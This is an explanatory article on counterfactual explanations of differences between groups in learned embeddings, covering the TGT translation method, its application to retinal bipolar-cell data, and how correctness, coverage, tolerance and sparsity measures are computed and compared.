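# Evaluating counterfactual explanations of group differences in learned embeddings: sparsity, faithfulness and real structure

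## What is a counterfactual explanation of the difference between groups in an embedding?

An embedding model takes data with many measurements per item and gives each item a position in a space of far fewer dimensions, often two, so that a person can view the data set as a map. The points on these maps tend to form groups. A counterfactual explanation of the difference between two groups is a change to the original measurements that would make the model place the members of one group where the other group lies. For cells, the explanation could be that raising the expression of three genes and lowering that of a fourth, by specified amounts, would make the model place cells from one group among those of the other.

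*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) introduced such explanations as global counterfactual explanations. They are intended for an analyst who learns an embedding, picks out groups of points in it, and then tries to work out what separates the groups. People mostly do that last step by hand. According to *VERA* (2024), which proposes a way to annotate two-dimensional embeddings automatically, the analyst loads the data into an interactive tool, selects some points, compares their feature values with those of all the other points, and writes a label on the map. The analyst then repeats this for each new embedding, since people normally make several with different algorithms and settings.

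### Bipolar cells as the running example

Bipolar cells are neurons in the retina that carry signals from the light-sensitive rods and cones to the ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain. Anatomists had long sorted bipolar cells into types by shape. In *Comprehensive Classification of Retinal Bipolar Neurons by Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Shekhar, Lapan and colleagues (2016) sorted them by gene activity instead. They measured single cells from mice and produced a table of 13,166 genes by 27,499 cells, which is too large to read directly. They drew a two-dimensional map of the data and ran a clustering algorithm on the expression profiles, which produced 26 clusters. Fourteen of these were bipolar cells, and one of the 14 contained two types, giving 15 bipolar types in total.

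The data set suits the purpose because its groups correspond to the anatomy of the cells as well as to clusters on the map. The team stained cells in the tissue for genes that marked a given cluster and compared the shapes of the stained cells with known anatomy. A larger study, *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina*, pooled 147,700 bipolar cells (about 19,800 from Shekhar and colleagues) and again found 15 clusters.

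The analyst's last step is to work out which genes would have to change, and by how much, for the model to place a cell of one type among cells of another.

### The model, the groups and the translation

The embedding model r is a function that takes a point with d features and returns a point with m coordinates, where m is smaller than d. In the example, d is the number of genes and m is 2.

Answering a counterfactual question requires a model that can place a cell nobody has measured. t-SNE, the most popular mapping algorithm in this field, cannot do this because it computes positions for a fixed set of points and learns no function, so adding a cell means running the whole algorithm again. *Interpretable dimensionality reduction of single cell transcriptome data with deep generative models* (Ding, Condon and Shah, 2018) introduced scvis, a neural network that includes the t-SNE objective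 in its training and learns a reusable mapping. Ding and colleagues trained it on the bipolar cells and then used the same mapping to place cells from a separate study of the whole retina. Plumb and colleagues use scvis as their r. Before giving the data to the network, Ding and colleagues compressed each cell to 100 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of genes, and an explanation in terms of mixtures would be of little use to a biologist. Plumb and colleagues, however, describe their features as the expression of individual genes.

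Their method formally requires only that r be differentiable, meaning that one can compute the slope of its output as its input changes. Even this requirement can be relaxed, because one can estimate the slope by changing each input slightly and observing the output, though this takes more computation. Reijnaers, van de Pavert and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, did this when they rebuilt the method from scratch, which let them apply it to embedding methods that don't use a neural network. Theirs is one of two published reproductions; the other is by Verma, Wagemans and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*.

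A group is a set of data points that lie together in the embedding. The analyst picks it by eye or with a clustering algorithm. Membership depends on position in the embedding, but each point still has all its original features, and the explanation has to be about those features.

Reijnaers and colleagues illustrate a counterfactual explanation with a bank that turns down a loan and tells the applicant that €422.86 more income a month would have changed the answer. This explanation is local because it covers one decision about one person. An explanation of a group difference is global in the sense that the same change must work for every member of the starting group.

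In principle the change could be any function of the input. Plumb and colleagues restrict it to a translation, which adds the same vector δ to every point:

t(x) = x + δ

They chose this form because its complexity is easy to count. If δ has four non-zero entries, the explanation involves four genes. But a translation shifts every point in a group by the same amount, so no δ can reproduce a target group that is much tighter or much more spread out than the starting group. Later work loosens this restriction. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) keeps one direction for a whole group but computes a separate scale k for each point, which gives x + kδ. Reijnaers and colleagues suggest multiplying features by a factor, which would give explanations such as "if your income were twice as large".

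### What the difference between means leaves out

The obvious candidate for δ is the mean of each gene over the target group minus its mean over the starting group. Plumb and colleagues call this the difference between means (DBM) and use it as their baseline.

The difference between means (DBM) has two problems as an explanation of an embedding. First, it nearly always changes every feature. Two groups of real cells will practically never have exactly the same average for any gene, so each gene gets a non-zero entry, however small. For two groups of bipolar cells, DBM produced many hundreds of these entries. Second, the size of an entry depends only on the data, so keeping the largest entries doesn't identify the genes the model responds to. A gene with a big difference in averages may barely shift a cell's position on the map.

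DBM's other fault is that it doesn't use r once the groups exist. A completely different model that yielded the same two groups would give the same DBM. Plumb and colleagues make the same complaint about statistical tests run feature by feature. With thousands of features, it is also hard to keep false positives low in these tests without missing real differences.

### The loss that TGT minimises

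Plumb and colleagues propose an algorithm called Transitive Global Translations (TGT) in place of DBM. It searches for a δ that works on the model and has few non-zero entries. The simplest case has one starting group and one target group, rather than many groups.

The ideal is that r(x + δ) falls in the target region for every x in the starting group. This is a yes-or-no condition, and an optimiser that follows slopes can do nothing with it. So Plumb and colleagues soften it in stages. First they replace "falls in the region" with a distance: for each shifted point, take the squared distance in the embedding to the nearest member of the target group. Finding the nearest member each time makes the optimisation awkward, so they measure the distance to the target group's mean embedding instead. Finally they shift one point, the average of the starting group, in place of all its members. Together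 with a penalty on the size of δ this gives

loss(δ) = ||r(x̄_start + δ) − r̄_target||² + λ||δ||₁

Here x̄_start is the average input of the starting group and r̄_target is the average position of the target group in the embedding. The first term is the squared distance in the embedding between the shifted starting average and r̄_target. In the second, ||δ||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of δ, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. When λ is zero, there is no limit on how many genes δ can change, and when λ is very high, the best solution is to change nothing.

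If r is linear, shifting a group's average works as well as shifting every member, because the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on δ. Plumb and colleagues derive the formula under that assumption but apply it to a neural network, where the assumption fails. When r is nonlinear, the average cell may not map to the average position of the cells in the embedding, and it may not resemble any actual cell. Separate measures are therefore needed afterwards to check whether the δ that suits the average also suits the members.

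### The link to compressed sensing

The reasoning for why a penalty on absolute values should yield a short list of genes comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has unknowns. Normally this is impossible because infinitely many signals fit the same measurements, but it becomes possible if we assume that only a few of the unknowns are non-zero.

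The parallel is exact when r is linear, so that r(x) = Ax for some table of weights A. To close the gap between the groups, δ must satisfy

Aδ = r̄_target − r̄_start

For a two-dimensional map, this gives two equations with as many unknowns as there are genes. The gap between the groups on the map serves as the measurement, and δ is the signal to recover.

In a simple example, a linear model maps three genes to one dimension with weights 1, 2 and 1, and the averages of two groups differ by 1 in every gene. The groups therefore lie 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 apart in the embedding. DBM is (1, 1, 1), which closes this gap exactly, as DBM always does for a linear model. But (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) also close it. The absolute values in these three explanations sum to 3, 4 and 2, so the penalty selects (0, 2, 0), which changes only the gene to which the model is most sensitive.

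Plumb and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a sparse explanation. The first is that a person can read it, which is true whatever the data are like. The second, which they present as a hope, is that the real phenomena behind the data often have a sparse structure too.

### Making the explanations agree

Real maps have more than two groups, and running the search separately for each pair could produce explanations that contradict one another. The explanation from group 0 to group 1 might change one gene, while the explanation from 1 back to 0 changes a different one. Or the explanations from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 might not add up to the one from 0 to 2. To prevent this, Plumb and colleagues require symmetry, meaning the explanation from group j to group i is the exact reverse of the one from i to j, and transitivity, meaning the explanations along a chain of groups add up to the direct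 one.

TGT stores the explanations in a form that cannot violate these properties, so it does not need to test for them or penalise violations. Group 0 is the reference, and the algorithm keeps one vector, called a basis translation, for each other group. For example, δ₁ leads from group 0 to group 1. The translation from group i to group j goes back from i to the reference and then forward to j, so it equals δⱼ − δᵢ. With 18 groups, 17 basis translations cover all 153 pairs.

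The training loop is short.

1. Set every basis translation to zero.
2. Draw two different groups i and j at random and form the translation between them from the basis.
3. Compute the loss above for that translation, and its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest).
4. Step against the gradient. If one of the two groups is the reference, only one basis translation is involved and it takes the whole step. Otherwise δⱼ takes half of the step, and δᵢ takes the other half with the opposite sign.
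5. Repeat until the vectors settle.

(Readers who go to the original should know that its pseudo-code tests for group 1 where its text makes group 0 the reference.)

For example, suppose there are three groups and three genes, and training has reached δ₁ = (2, 0, −1) and δ₂ = (2, 3, 0). The algorithm draws groups 1 and 2, whose translation is δ₂ − δ₁ = (0, 3, 1). If the gradient times the step size is (0, 0.2, 1), the algorithm subtracts half of this, (0, 0.1, 0.5), from δ₂ and adds the same amount to δ₁.

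| Translation | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 → 1, which is δ₁ | (2, 0, −1) | (2, 0.1, −0.5) |
| 0 → 2, which is δ₂ | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 2.9, −0.5) |
| 1 → 2, which is δ₂ − δ₁ | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 2.8, 0) |

In either column, the first and third rows add up to the second, so the translations are transitive. They are also symmetric, because the translation from 2 to 1 is δ₁ − δ₂, the third row with its signs flipped. Both properties hold throughout training, including at the start, when all the vectors are zero and explain nothing. The two halves together move the translation from 1 to 2 by exactly one full step, from (0, 3, 1) to (0, 2.8, 0).

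The table also shows that removing the third gene from the explanation for 1 → 2 added the second gene to 0 → 1 and the third gene to 0 → 2. Each update penalizes only the explanation for the sampled pair, and making that explanation sparser can make two others less sparse. λ therefore controls the number of genes only roughly. To get a k-sparse explanation (at most k features change), Plumb and colleagues keep the k entries with the largest absolute values after training.

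That cut can break transitivity, which holds for the vectors that TGT learns. For example, trimming each row of the "before" column to its largest entry turns the translation 0 → 1 into (2, 0, 0) and 1 → 2 into (0, 3, 0). These add up to (2, 3, 0), but the trimmed translation 0 → 2 is (0, 3, 0). Trimming preserves symmetry, because a vector and its negative have their largest entries in the same positions.

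DBM is consistent without any of this because it is a difference of two averages. In effect, it assigns each group a position in feature space and subtracts one position from another. TGT does the same, but chooses the positions to suit the model and the penalty. The choice of reference group therefore doesn't affect the best solution, as Plumb and colleagues also point out, because changing it only moves the origin.

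### Why not average an existing method?

By 2020 there were many tools for explaining single predictions, and Plumb and colleagues tested whether averaging one of them over a group would explain the difference between groups. They used Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017), which compares an input with a baseline input and divides the difference in a classifier's output among the features. They chose it because it looked like the best candidate, since its attributions are symmetrical and transitive for a fixed output class.

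An embedding has no output classes, so they first trained a classifier on top of it to predict which group a point belongs to. To explain how group B differs from group A, they computed attributions for the classifier's "B" output at every point in B, using each point in A in turn as the baseline, and averaged the results.

The first difficulty was comparing the result with TGT. An attribution is a share of credit, which can't be added to a cell to see where the cell would move, so the measures for counterfactuals do not apply. Plumb and colleagues knew of no reliable measure that covers both kinds of explanation, so they used a small artificial data set with four features. The first two create the groups, the third is noise, and the fourth is a slightly noisy copy of the first. The averaged attributions gave weight to the first two features and the copy, but not to the noise. They infer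 from this that the method would probably find less sparse explanations than TGT. That seems right, though it is no evidence that the attributions were wrong about the model, because a model that receives both a feature and its copy may well depend on both.

The second, more serious difficulty is that Integrated Gradients is consistent for one fixed class, and here the class changes with the pair, because A to B uses the "B" output and B to A uses the "A" output. The averaged attributions were inconsistent. Averaging over all classes to restore a common reference gave zero for every feature, as one would expect if the classifier's outputs are probabilities, since these always sum to one and leave no total change to divide among the features. Leaving out the classes of either or both groups brought the inconsistency back. These results rule out one simple way of averaging one method on one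 toy data set. They do not prove that no average of local explanations could work, and Plumb and colleagues claim only that the extension is not simple.

### Short, true to the model, true of the data

Suppose TGT returns four genes for the change from one type of bipolar cell to another. A biologist who wants to rely on that answer has three separate questions to ask about it.

One criterion is whether the explanation is short. Plumb and colleagues use the number of features in an explanation, such as genes, as a proxy for how well a person can understand it. Finding out whether a list of four genes helps anyone would take experiments with people.

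An explanation is faithful if it is true to the model, which one can check without any biological knowledge. The test is to apply the change to every cell in the starting group, run the changed cells through r, and see where they fall in the embedding. Plumb and colleagues score the result with two proportions, correctness and coverage. An explanation can score well on both even if the model badly misrepresents the cells.

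Checking an explanation against the model cannot establish whether it is true of the data. The groups might be an artifact of the embedding, or they might be real but differ in genes other than the four on the list. Plumb and colleagues note that every analysis of an embedding assumes that the model has learned something meaningful. They regard that concern as largely separate from their own work, which aims to explain r. They accept that if retraining changes the embedding, TGT should give different explanations. Two training runs on the same cells could therefore produce different lists of genes, each faithful to its own model.

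The three-gene example from earlier shows that these questions can have different answers. The translation (0, 2, 0) changes only one gene, the fewest possible, and moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other on the map. But the groups differ by 1 in all three genes, so this translation does not produce the target group's average profile. DBM does produce that profile, but it changes all three genes.

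## How is faithfulness to the embedding model measured?

Plumb and colleagues score a translation with two proportions, correctness and coverage. Both depend on a tolerance ε, the largest squared distance in the embedding at which two points count as close.

Correctness is the share of changed points that land close to some member of the target group:

correctness(i → j) = (1/|Xᵢ|) · Σ_{x ∈ Xᵢ} 1[ some x′ ∈ Xⱼ has ||r(x + δ) − r(x′)||² ≤ ε ]

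Coverage is the share of target-group members that have some changed point close to them:

coverage(i → j) = (1/|Xⱼ|) · Σ_{x′ ∈ Xⱼ} 1[ some x ∈ Xᵢ has ||r(x + δ) − r(x′)||² ≤ ε ]

Here Xᵢ is the starting group, Xⱼ is the target group, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. (The versions printed by Reijnaers and colleagues mix up the two groups under the sums, so it is safer to copy the formulas from the original paper.)

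### A worked example with unequal groups

Suppose each point has a single feature and the model returns it unchanged, so r(x) = x. Group A is {0.9, 1, 1.1}, group B is {10, 12, 14}, and ε is 0.25, so two points count as close if they are at most 0.5 apart. The group means are 1 and 12, and the translation from A to B is δ = 11.

Adding 11 to A gives {11.9, 12, 12.1}. All three points are within 0.1 of the member of B at 12, so correctness is 3/3. The members of B at 10 and 14 are each 1.9 away from the nearest changed point, so coverage is 1/3. In the other direction, subtracting 11 from B gives {−1, 1, 3}. Only the point at 1 is near A, so correctness is 1/3. That point is within 0.1 of every member of A, so coverage is 3/3.

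No other translation would improve the coverage from A to B. A shifted copy of A is always 0.2 wide, so with a margin of 0.5 at each end it spans 1.2, which is less than the distance of 2 between the members of B. The low score therefore reflects the use of a translation, not the particular δ.

It therefore helps to read the two measures together. High correctness with low coverage in one direction, and low correctness with high coverage in the other, suggests that the target group in the first direction is more spread out than the starting group. If both measures are low in the same direction, most of the changed points miss the target group, either because δ is wrong or because the groups have different shapes. Plumb and colleagues illustrate the problem with groups of unequal spread, and Reijnaers and colleagues found it again with other data sets and embedding methods.

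### Why the two averages coincide for a linear model

Reversing the direction swaps the scores in the example, as it does for every linear model. Let r(x) = Ax, and let δ be the translation from group i to group j. By symmetry, the translation from j to i is −δ.

A point x in group i counts towards correctness from i to j if some x′ in group j satisfies

||A(x + δ) − Ax′||² ≤ ε

The same x counts towards coverage from j to i if some x′ in group j satisfies

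||A(x′ − δ) − Ax||² ≤ ε

The vector inside the first pair of bars is A(x + δ − x′), and the vector inside the second is its negative, so they have the same length. The two conditions pick out the same members of group i, and both scores divide by the size of group i. Hence

correctness(i → j) = coverage(j → i)

Average correctness equals average coverage when both are taken over all ordered pairs, because every pair is counted in both directions. Adding a constant to r, as principal component analysis (PCA) does when it centres the data, changes neither measure because the constant cancels.

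When Reijnaers and colleagues applied TGT to PCA maps of the Boston Housing data with five features, average correctness and average coverage were both 0.908. The table of coverage scores was the table of correctness scores with rows and columns swapped. For a linear embedding, reporting the second average therefore adds no information.

The argument does not hold for a neural network, because adding δ to one point may move its embedding by a different amount than subtracting δ from another does. A gap between the two averages is therefore a sign that the model's curvature matters for these translations. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that curvature doesn't matter, since the differences could cancel across pairs.

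### The tolerance

All these scores depend heavily on ε. In the worked example, raising ε from 0.25 to 3.61 (the square of 1.9) makes all four scores 3/3 for the same groups and translation. At ε = 82.81, correctness from A to B is 3/3 even for δ = 0, which changes nothing. A simple precaution is to report the scores for δ = 0 at the chosen ε.

Plumb and colleagues raise ε until each group's similarity to itself, meaning the correctness of the zero translation from the group to itself, is between 0.95 and 1. Read literally, this rule does not constrain ε, because every point is at distance zero from itself and the printed formula therefore gives 1 at any ε, including zero.

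The actual calculation probably differed from the printed formula. According to Reijnaers and colleagues, the original code takes the mean, minimum and maximum of the diagonal of the correctness table, where each group is compared with itself. They publish the means of these diagonals for their own experiments, and many are below 1. For PCA the mean is 0.96 on the Iris data and 0.94 on the Glass data. The printed formula cannot have produced these values, because PCA always gives the same point the same position. A variational autoencoder such as scvis could produce such values by chance, because it can draw a slightly different position each time it embeds the same point.

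The most likely explanation is that the code doesn't count a point as its own neighbour, though the published numbers don't prove this. The rule would then make sense, because it would choose an ε at which at least 95% of a group's members have another member close by.

Even so, the same ε applies to every group, so it must be large enough for the most spread-out one. In the worked example, members of A have a neighbour at ε = 0.01, while members of B need ε = 4. At ε = 4 all the scores are perfect, so they no longer show the difference in spread between the groups. Each target group could have its own tolerance, but then, for a linear model, correctness in one direction would not necessarily equal coverage in the other.

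The scale of the embedding matters as much as ε does. Multiplying every coordinate by s multiplies every squared distance by s², so shrinking an embedding to a tenth of its size has the same effect as making ε a hundred times larger. This became a problem for Reijnaers and colleagues when they compared seven embedding methods. If an embedding's variance is smaller than ε, most points are close to most others, and a poor translation can score very well.

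They responded by rescaling each map to a variance of 10, a standard deviation of about 3.16. For the data sets they shared with Plumb and colleagues, they kept the values of ε from the original code, which the original paper does not give: 0.75 for Iris, 1 for Heart Disease and 1.5 for Boston Housing. They set similar values, up to 1.75, for three new data sets. Because ε is a squared distance, these values allow a tolerance of between 0.27 and 0.42 standard deviations.

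Rescaling each map by a single factor makes scores from different methods easier to compare, but only partly solves the problem, because the overall variance depends on the gaps between groups and on outliers as well as on the spread within groups. Reijnaers and colleagues kept outliers when computing the factor because some of them might be a real group. The automatic rescaling failed for one method on the Glass data, so they enlarged that map by a further factor of 20 by hand.

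Another limitation is that the scores barely depend on the second coordinate in the Wine data. The first principal component holds 99.81% of the variance, so the second coordinate runs only from roughly 1.0 to 1.7 on the rescaled map. With ε = 1, two points can differ by almost that full range and still count as close.

The fixed values also sometimes fail to satisfy the original rule. Average self-similarity was 0.83 on Boston Housing with locally linear embedding, which tries to preserve each point's local neighbourhood. Reijnaers and colleagues suggest that deriving ε from the variance of each map, with some treatment of outliers, would be more robust. That seems right, and until someone does it, a correctness score is nearly uninterpretable unless ε and the scale of the map are reported with it.

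### Assignment to the target cluster

One way to avoid choosing ε is to use a clustering algorithm. In work on counterfactual explanations for clustering, a changed point is valid if the algorithm would assign it to the intended cluster. For an embedding, this would mean clustering the positions r(x) and checking whether the algorithm assigns r(x + δ) to the intended cluster.

The test is easiest for k-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. In the worked example the centres are 1 and 12, so the boundary is at 6.5. The translation δ = 6 moves A to {6.9, 7, 7.1}, and all three points count as valid members of B, although even the closest is 2.9 away from any real member. A translation of 1,000 would also be valid, because B has no upper boundary.

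*Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering* (Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first of these problems. The closest point that satisfies the assignment rule always lies on the boundary between the two clusters, so a method that minimises the change stops there. The paper adds a plausibility factor that moves the point further into the target cluster. When the factor is 0, the point stays on the boundary, and when it is 1, the point lies on the parallel plane through the target's centre.

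With more than two clusters, crossing the boundary between the start and the target may lead into a third cluster. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, measured how often this happens. They took the nearest point on the boundary between the two centres, which is what Vardakas and colleagues' method returns when the plausibility factor is 0, and found that it belonged to the target cluster in 80.6% of about 26 million cases. Their method searches the target's whole region, so its counterfactuals belong to the target cluster by construction. They also address the unbounded regions by keeping each feature within its observed range and shrinking the region towards its centre.

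Assignment to a named target is a fairly demanding form of validity. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define a weak form for classifiers that requires only that the class change. On a map with 18 groups, a translation could meet this requirement by moving every cell to the wrong group.

Many clustering algorithms cannot assign a new point without running again on the whole data set. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*, Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a classifier on representative points from each cluster and using its predicted probabilities of cluster membership. This works with any clustering algorithm, but the score then describes the classifier rather than the clustering. In *ExDBSCAN*, Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to substitute classifiers in general, because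 a substitute has its own measure of which points are similar.

Matthews and colleagues work with DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters out of dense regions. A core point is one with at least a minimum number of points within a set radius. They count a changed point as valid if it lies within that radius of a core point of the target cluster, and they leave the original clustering as it was. This is nearly the same as correctness, with two useful differences. A lone point at the edge of the target group can't make a counterfactual valid, and the radius comes from the clustering, so nobody has to choose it afterwards to score the explanation. (It is still a choice. With a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of three points, group B has no core points and DBSCAN would treat it as noise.)

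Spagnol and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no answer with a graded score for k-means:

score = 1 − (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

Here d is the distance from the changed point to the target's centre, d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest such distances among the target's members, and the score is cut off at 0 and 1. The score was designed to guide a search, and it helps because it rises as a candidate gets closer. It is odd as a measure of faithfulness, because the real members of B at 10 and 14 would each score 0, since they are the farthest from their own centre.

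None of these measures corresponds to coverage, because the methods explain one point at a time and a single point cannot cover a group. If one applied these measures to a group translation, validity would be 100% even if every changed point landed on the same spot in the target cluster.

### Distances between means and between distributions

An even simpler measure is the distance between the mean of the changed points and the mean of the target group. It needs no tolerance or clustering, and it is close to what TGT minimises. In the worked example, this distance is zero in both directions even though the groups differ in spread. It can also be zero when no changed point lands near a member of the target group. If B had only the members 10 and 14, its mean would still be 12 and δ = 11 would still give a distance of zero, but every changed point would land in the empty space between the two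 members, and correctness and coverage would both be 0.

A distance between whole distributions takes spread and shape into account. One example is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Spagnol and colleagues use for picking representative points. Applied to changed points z and target positions y, its square is

MMD² = mean k(z, z′) − 2 · mean k(z, y) + mean k(y, y′)

The kernel k measures the similarity of two points, from 1 for identical positions down towards 0 for distant ones. The first and last terms average k over pairs within each set, and the middle term averages it over pairs with one point from each set. If the two sets are identical, the result is zero.

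The table shows the measures for the example, with k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²) as the MMD kernel and the poor translation δ = 6 added.

| Measure | A → B, δ = 11 | B → A, δ = −11 | A → B, δ = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness (ε = 0.25) | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Coverage (ε = 0.25) | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| Assigned to the target by k-means | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Mean graded score of Spagnol and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0 |
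| Distance between means | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| MMD² | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.33 |

MMD detects the difference in spread, but it gives the same value in both directions, so it can't distinguish a changed group that is too narrow from one that is too wide. Its kernel width also acts as a tolerance. With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/100), the 0.64 in the first column falls to 0.002.

Distances between distributions, such as MMD, detect differences in proportions, which correctness and coverage both miss. Suppose the target group has 90 cells in one spot and 10 in another, and the changed group has 10 in the first and 90 in the second. Every changed cell has a target cell nearby and every target cell has a changed cell nearby, so both scores are perfect, but MMD would be well above zero. For most purposes correctness and coverage are still more useful, because they are easy to interpret and separate two kinds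 of failure, but a distributional distance is a sensible addition when the groups have internal structure.

### Averaging over pairs

Plumb and colleagues plot correctness averaged over all ordered pairs of groups. A map with 18 groups has 306 such pairs. Suppose correctness is 1 for every pair except the 17 that translate into one particular group, where it is 0. The average is still 0.94, so a biologist interested in that group could not tell from the average that every translation into it fails.

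Averaging over the two directions also removes the pattern that made the two measures informative. In the worked example, correctness and coverage both average 2/3, but two groups of equal spread with a slightly inaccurate translation could give the same averages.

The Iris results may be a real case of this. Reijnaers and colleagues report that average coverage fell from 0.833 to 0.66 when they retrained the embedding and redrew the groups. Three groups give six ordered pairs, and these values are about 5/6 and 4/6. One pair failing completely in the original and two in the reproduction would produce these averages, but so would other combinations. A full table of pairs would show which occurred, and it is small when there are few groups. For many groups, reporting the lowest score and its pair would be a reasonable minimum.

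The average also depends on how the comparisons are weighted. The 80.6% that Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim report pools all comparisons, 96% of which come from a single large data set on diabetes. Weighting their ten data sets equally raises the figure to 83.3%. Three of the ten have only two clusters, so there is no third cluster to land in and the score has to be 100%. The equal-weight average of the other seven is 76.1%. Group translations involve a similar choice. Weighting every pair equally lets a group of 20 cells count as much as a group of 5,000, while weighting every cell equally lets the large groups dominate.

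### Scoring on the points used for fitting

TGT learns δ from the group averages. Plumb and colleagues then pick the penalty λ that gives the highest correctness at each number of features k, and they do not describe scoring on held-out points. Reijnaers and colleagues trained five times at each of eleven values of λ and kept the best set of translations for each k, so each of their scores is the best of 55 runs.

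Choosing the best of many runs favours runs that happen to suit the particular points being scored, so the published scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new members of the same groups. The effect should be small for groups of thousands of cells, because leaving out half the cells barely changes the average. It could be larger for Iris, which has only 150 flowers.

The standard remedy is to divide each group into three parts, then learn δ on the first, choose λ on the second and compute the scores on the third. A complication specific to these measures is that correctness depends on the distance to the nearest member of the target group, which is usually larger when only a third of the members are present, so the score can fall even if δ is perfect. To know what score to expect, one can compute the correctness of the zero translation between two held-out parts of the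 same group. The same comparison can be used to choose ε without the flaw in the printed rule, because no point appears in both parts and so none can match itself.

The embedding model can stay fixed throughout, even if it saw every point in training, as the autoencoder of Reijnaers and colleagues did, because faithfulness concerns the model as it is. But a network may place its training points more neatly than new ones, so anyone who wants to apply an explanation to cells from a later experiment should also hold some cells out of r's training data.

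## How is sparsity measured, and does it help people understand?

An explanation that changes every gene can score perfectly on both correctness and coverage. Plumb and colleagues therefore report these scores with the number of features changed, which they use as a proxy for readability. This proxy assumes that counting features is the right way to measure an explanation's length and that people understand short explanations better.

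### Four measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the count k, the number of non-zero entries in δ. TGT's penalty uses a different quantity, ||δ||₁, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. Some researchers divide the count by the number of available features to get k/d, as the benchmark library *CEL* (2026) does. Others use the Hoyer measure, which describes how concentrated the change is:

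Hoyer(δ) = (√d − ||δ||₁ / ||δ||₂) / (√d − 1)

Here ||δ||₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *DeepHoyer* (2019) explains that the measure is 1 when only one entry is non-zero, is 0 when all entries are equal, and does not change when δ is multiplied by a constant.

The table applies these measures to two translations of four features, a and b, and to b multiplied by ten.

| Translation | Count k | k/d | Sum of absolute changes | Hoyer |
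| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = (3, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.59 |
| b = (4, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 10b = (40, 5, 5, 0) | 3 | 0.75 | 50 | 0.77 |

By the count, a is sparser than b. By the sum and by Hoyer, b is sparser than a. Hoyer also prefers 10b to a, although 10b changes more features and changes them far more. (The sum and Hoyer both depend on the units of the features, while the count does not.)

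The count and k/d always give the same ranking within one data set, but they can give different rankings across data sets. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim looked for the fewest features that would move a point into another cluster. On average they needed 1.79 of the 4 features in Iris and 3.88 of the 30 in a breast cancer data set, so the breast cancer data set has the higher count but the lower k/d (0.129 against 0.448). They think the raw count can mislead in such comparisons. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, calls the average count the more human-friendly measure, because users can see from it how many things would have to change, regardless of how many features the model has.

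For someone who has to read the explanation, the count is the better choice. If the model uses all 13,166 genes in the bipolar cell table, an explanation that changes 250 of them equally has a k/d of 0.019 and a Hoyer score of 0.87. It is very sparse by both measures, but a biologist still has 250 genes to read. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria. Only the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, met them all, although Hoyer did too when the number of entries was fixed. But the criteria concern vectors in general, and meeting them doesn't make a measure a good guide to what people can read. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless uses Hoyer to score how understandable image explanations are.

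Any reported sparsity figure depends on the threshold for counting a change and on the direction of the scale. The threshold matters because an optimiser often leaves tiny values where one would expect zeros. In one of TGT's explanations for the four-feature artificial data set, the entries are −1.09, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.00, so the count is 3, or 1 if changes smaller than 0.05 are ignored. A higher "sparsity" means fewer changes in the normalised version that *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* describes, but more changes in *CEL*.

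### Few changes and small changes

Minimising the size of a change usually doesn't produce a short list of features. When Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim minimised squared distance without limiting the number of features, their explanations changed 99.4% to 100% of them. The earlier three-gene model, with weights 1, 2 and 1 and a gap of 4, shows why. The translation (0, 2, 0) closes the gap with a squared length of 4. Spreading the change over all three genes, as (0.67, 1.33, 0.67), also closes it, with a squared length of only 2.67.

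Conversely, a short list can require an implausibly large change. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who could get a loan if their credit history were 15 years long instead of 3. Only one feature changes, but the applicant would have to have started borrowing at age six. Sun, Wang and Rudin's method replaces the applicant's features with those of a typical accepted applicant, and they find that fewer replacements tend to be enough when the two applicants are very different.

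The penalty in TGT discourages large changes, but k does not measure their size. Publishing the size of each change alongside k would therefore help. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) does this for flight data. Its explanations changed a median of 3 to 5 features in four scenarios, and it reports separately how far each feature moved.

### How TGT is scored at a chosen k

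To tune λ for each k, Plumb and colleagues cut each translation to its k largest entries and then compute correctness and coverage, so the scores measure the explanation that the reader sees.

The same three-gene model shows why the best λ depends on k. For each of three values of λ, the table gives the translation that minimises the loss. At λ = 0 many translations are equally good, so the table gives the one that gradient descent reaches from zero. The last two columns show how far each translation moves the group average on the map, where the target is 4 away.

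| λ | Translation before the cut | Movement with k = 3 | Movement with k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.67, 1.33, 0.67) | 4 | 2.67 |
| 1 | (0, 1.875, 0) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | (0, 1.5, 0) | 3 | 3 |

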